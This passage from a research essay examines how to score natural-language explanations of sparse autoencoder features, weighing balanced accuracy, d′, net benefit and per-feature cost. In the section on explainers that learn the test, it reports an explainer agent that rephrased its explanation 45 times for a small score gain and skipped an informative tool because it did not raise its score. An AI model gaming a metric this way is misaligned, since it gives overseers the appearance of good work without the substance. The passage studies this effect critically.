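The first explanation is exact, but the scorer applies it imperfectly, with a hit rate of 0.90 and false-alarm rates of 0.0005 on random negatives and 0.10 on hard negatives. The next table gives the resulting scores.

| Explanation | Balanced accuracy, random | d′, random | d′, hard | Precision in ordinary text |
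|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop after a negation" | 0.950 | 4.57 | 2.56 | 90% (79–96) |
| "the word stop" | 0.988 | 4.63 | 0.41 | 50% (42–57) |
| "commands and refusals" | 0.935 | 3.05 | 0.36 | 6% (5–6) |

With random negatives, balanced accuracy and d′ are higher for "the word stop" than for the exact explanation. Precision and d′ on hard negatives, however, are much higher for the exact explanation. On a test with five texts of each kind, "the word stop" would get a perfect score 88 per cent of the time, the exact explanation 59 per cent, and "commands and refusals" 51 per cent.

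The ranges for precision are conservative because they combine the least and most favourable ends of the 95 per cent intervals for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that flags harmful text, reports the lower end of such a range for assumed rates of harmful text of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The ranges here do not overlap, but separating them takes thousands of random negatives. With only 100 random negatives, "the word stop" would cause no false alarms in 61 per cent of tests.

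### Why the ranking reverses

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to changes in the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Replacing the exact explanation with "the word stop" raises the hit rate by 0.08 and the false-alarm rate by 0.0045, so balanced accuracy goes up. But non-activating texts are 199 times as common as activating ones, so on ordinary text the replacement adds about 11 false alarms for each extra hit.

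| In 100,000 ordinary texts | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word stop after a negation" | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| "the word stop" | 490 | 10 | 498 |
| "commands and refusals" | 475 | 25 | 7,960 |

"The word stop" finds 40 more activating texts at the price of 448 more false alarms.

d′ goes wrong because the normal model doesn't fit. On the z scale, the tenfold rise in false alarms costs 0.71 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.77 gained from the higher hit rate. The model therefore treats the two explanations as nearly equal and the scorer as stricter with the exact one. If that were right, a stricter scorer could use "the word stop" to bring the false-alarm rate down to 0.0005 and still have a hit rate of 0.91.

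About 53 of the 10,000 random negatives contain "stop" without a negation, and they cause nearly all of the 50 false alarms. They fit the explanation "the word stop" about as well as the activating texts do, so any scorer strict enough to reject 90 per cent of them would also reject most activating texts. With a d′ of 0.41 between the two groups, its hit rate would fall to about 0.19. With the exact explanation, the scorer can reject all but five of the 53.

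Hard negatives reveal the problem because they consist entirely of the texts that matter. But they barely distinguish "the word stop" (d′ = 0.41) from "commands and refusals" (d′ = 0.36). Random negatives do distinguish the two, because "commands and refusals" also fits hundreds of texts without the word "stop".

### Should the numbers become one score?

Averaging the two AUCs would hide important differences between explanations. Under the normal model, the average is 0.98 for the exact explanation, 0.81 for "the word stop" and 0.79 for "commands and refusals". The last two explanations look almost equally good, although one causes 16 times as many false alarms in ordinary text as the other.

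Averaging different kinds of tests has a similar problem. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that tests on model-written texts give low scores to broad explanations and high scores to slightly narrow ones, while detection and similar tests give low scores to narrow explanations and high scores to slightly broad ones. An explanation that is too broad could therefore get the same average as one that is too narrow.

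A single number makes sense when it reflects the cost of each mistake. Medicine has a standard way to do this. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, define the net benefit of a test on n patients as

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × p/(1 − p)

where p is the lowest probability of disease at which someone would choose treatment. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent, but not if it were lower, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, call such a ratio an exchange rate.

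The next table applies the formula to the three explanations. It gives each one's net benefit, which is the number of hits per 100,000 ordinary texts minus a penalty for false alarms.

| One miss is as bad as | "stop after a negation" | "the word stop" | "commands and refusals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 false alarms | 200 | −2,000 | −39,325 |
| 1 false alarm | 400 | −8 | −7,485 |
| 11 false alarms | 445 | 445 | −249 |
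| 100 false alarms | 450 | 485 | 395 |

The exact explanation is best until a miss is as bad as about 11 false alarms. Beyond that, "the word stop" is better. "Commands and refusals" is never the best choice, because "the word stop" has both a higher hit rate and fewer false alarms.

An auditor looking for dangerous features would probably be near the bottom of the table. If an explanation leaves out some of the texts on which a feature fires, the auditor may never look at them. A false alarm does little harm, because the auditor can run the network on the text and see that the feature is inactive. A broad explanation can therefore be a good search tool.

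Someone labelling a circuit, a group of features that together carry out some task, would be nearer the top. A false alarm there can become a false claim about how the network works. McCann also warns that a claim that a model uses "a plural-noun feature" for some task means only that it uses one of the many features with that label.

Balanced accuracy also implies an exchange rate between misses and false alarms. It ranks explanations in the same order as net benefit does when one miss is as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the firing rate. For the "stop" feature, that is 199 false alarms per miss. Probably few people who use balanced accuracy intend this rate, which also changes from feature to feature.

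The same choice arises when a tester sets the threshold for graded answers. *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tuberculosis tests for cattle, describes two methods. One picks the threshold that maximises H − F, which also maximises balanced accuracy. The other minimises the expected cost:

cost = (cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm) × π(1 − H) + (1 − π)F

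A tester who has published graded answers for every text lets each reader apply a different exchange rate without running the scorer again.

### What an explanation is worth to its reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves someone's decisions. Their method requires the possible states of the world, the available actions, a score for each action in each state, and the probability of each state before the decision. They then compare the best possible performance with the information to the best possible without it.

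In the "stop" example, the state is whether the feature fires on a text, and the decision is whether to treat the text as activating. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Without an explanation, the best policy is to answer no every time, which is right for 99.5 per cent of ordinary texts. A reader who has the scorer's answers for the exact explanation can be right 99.9 per cent of the time. The scorer's answers for "the word stop" add nothing, because slightly more than half of the yes answers are wrong and a rational reader would ignore them. They become valuable if a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm.

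Guo and colleagues also tried their method on an audit. They trained two models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and tested whether SAE explanations could reveal which was which. For an ideal decision-maker, the explanations of the three most important features provided nearly all the available information. They used the language model Qwen3-14B in place of human auditors. Its accuracy did not improve when it was given one feature and rose by only 4 percentage points when it was given five. An explanation can therefore contain useful information that its reader fails to use. Human auditors might do better or worse. The study also scored only accuracy, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad.

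Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, warns that "detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many different tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how common toxic training is and how the researchers score the answers. User studies often give people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. Explanation tests can have the same flaw. A scorer that isn't given the exchange rate has to guess how cautious to be when it answers yes or no. If it gives graded answers instead, the tester can apply the exchange rate afterwards.

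Some evaluations don't need an exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues recommend the decision-based method when a test is close to clinical use, and consider ordinary accuracy measures essential before that. Similarly, someone developing an explainer could start with the two AUCs and calculate net benefit only when the explanations have a definite use.

### The cost per feature

The full procedure takes 10,400 judgements per explanation, plus those for the shuffled explanation. At about 650 input tokens each, the 10,400 judgements use 6.8 million tokens, or 400 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for detection on 100 texts in batches. At the prices behind their estimates, that would cost a little over $2 per explanation, or about $80 million for an SAE with 34 million features. For comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that investigates a feature before explaining it, at a cost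 of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

Most explanations don't need the full test. A first round with 100 activating texts, 100 random negatives and 50 hard negatives takes 250 judgements and about ten times as many tokens as the batched test. In the "stop" example, "commands and refusals" would cause about eight false alarms on the random negatives, and "the word stop" would cause about 47 on the hard negatives, compared with five for the exact explanation. Only a claim about precision needs the 10,000 random negatives. A claim about a whole SAE can be based on a random sample of its features.

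For explanations that name a word or phrase, a regular expression can check millions of texts with very little compute. For other explanations, a small, fast scorer could judge every text first and pass only the texts it accepts to a better scorer. The tester would have to treat the two as one scorer that accepts a text only if both do, because the first scorer's misses lower the combined hit rate. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* studies such combinations in medicine. The best combination depends on how common the disease is and on the benefits and harms of treatment, and a test with an excellent balance of hits and false alarms may not be the best choice once its price is considered.

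Choosing which features to test can also save money. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* ranked the features of a protein model by the share of their firings that fell on a single amino acid, which a computer can calculate without using any judgements. With a budget of 17 judgements, this ranking found interpretable features 18 percentage points more often than ranking by stability did, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −6 to 41. Such a ranking also favours simple features, so it is unsuitable for estimating an SAE's average score.

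### Explainers that learn the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it, and McCann expects this to happen with detection scores. If researchers select explainers by how well their explanations predict activations, generic explanations that fit many similar features will score well, and the score won't reward details that distinguish one feature from the others.

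The agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne shows how this can happen. On one feature, it tested four theories and then, without investigating further, rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row for a 2 per cent improvement. It rarely used its tool for changing a feature's activation and observing the effect on the model's output, because the results did not raise its score. Both the agent and the standard pipeline did worse than a simple script that tried several ways of writing an explanation and kept the highest-scoring one.

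Optimisation can also improve explanations. *SAEExplainer* trains an explainer to prefer explanations from which another model can write texts that activate the feature. For the earlier of two layers in Gemma 2 9B, 46 per cent of the texts written from its explanations activated the feature, compared with 40 per cent for the best existing explanations. On a separate test of how well explanations identify activating inputs, it scored 77.3 against 77.0, so most of the gain was on the measure closest to the training goal. On Gemma 2 27B, however, the score on that separate test rose by 4 to 9 points.

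The training goal uses only the highest activation among the written texts, so an explanation that omits most of what the feature responds to can still score well if one text activates the feature strongly. For a feature related to the programming language Dart, a written text reached an activation of 135.5, compared with a recorded maximum of 80.6. An explainer trained this way may learn to describe what activates a feature most strongly and neglect more ordinary cases.

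The proposed procedure would be subject to the same pressure. If an explainer were trained on the hard negatives, it could learn to add an exception for each one. A final test therefore needs new texts, a scorer from a different developer and, ideally, hard negatives from another source. New texts alone would not help if the explainer had learned which wording gets high scores from a particular scorer.

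### When experts score below a machine

Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 explanations from Delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, by hand and judged 19 unsatisfactory. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. They then compared Delphi with their agent and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

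| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts' explanation scored highest for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne still consider the experts' explanations better because those explanations cover unusual cases, describe effects on the model's output and state clear limits. They suggest that such qualifications confuse the scorer.

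One feature supports this view. Delphi's explanation of it, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. Every text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, and the other two phrases are too rare to cause many false alarms on random text. A scorer that applied both explanations correctly should therefore have given them similar scores.

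But the result doesn't show that the expert's explanation is much better. A balanced accuracy of 0.975 requires a hit rate of at least 0.95, so the phrases that Delphi left out can account for no more than about 5 per cent of the activating texts in the test.

A strict threshold could explain part of the experts' low scores. Suppose a long explanation raises the scorer's threshold, so that it accepts 20 per cent of activating texts and 2 per cent of the others. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.59, but under the normal model its AUC is 0.80. The experts are only 1.6 points behind on embedding scores, which require no yes-or-no judgement from a language model. This is weak evidence for a strict threshold, because embedding scores mostly reflect subject matter.

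Strictness can't explain every low score. For a feature that the expert described as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, the detection score was 30.5 per cent. A score below 50 means the scorer accepted a larger share of non-activating texts than of activating ones, and under the equal-variance model a threshold alone can't cause that. Either the scorer misinterpreted the explanation or the explanation was wrong.

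The comparison has other weaknesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automatic explanations and also scored all three sets, so explanations in its own style may have been easier for it to apply. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the experts' explanations better by criteria they set themselves. The sample is also small, at 27 features.

Some of the experts' explanations described a feature's effect on the output rather than the input that activates it. One expert's explanation, that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications, scored 55 per cent on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they examined are mainly about the model's output. The proposed procedure would not help with these, because it tests only when a feature fires. Testing explanations of these features requires changing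 the feature's activation and measuring what happens to the output.

For the other features, graded answers and separate hit and false-alarm rates would show whether the scorer was too strict or unable to use the explanation. When an explanation names exact phrases, a regular expression can test it without the scorer. If a search for "so far", "thus far" and "to date" predicts the activations well, the expert's explanation was right and the error was in the scoring.
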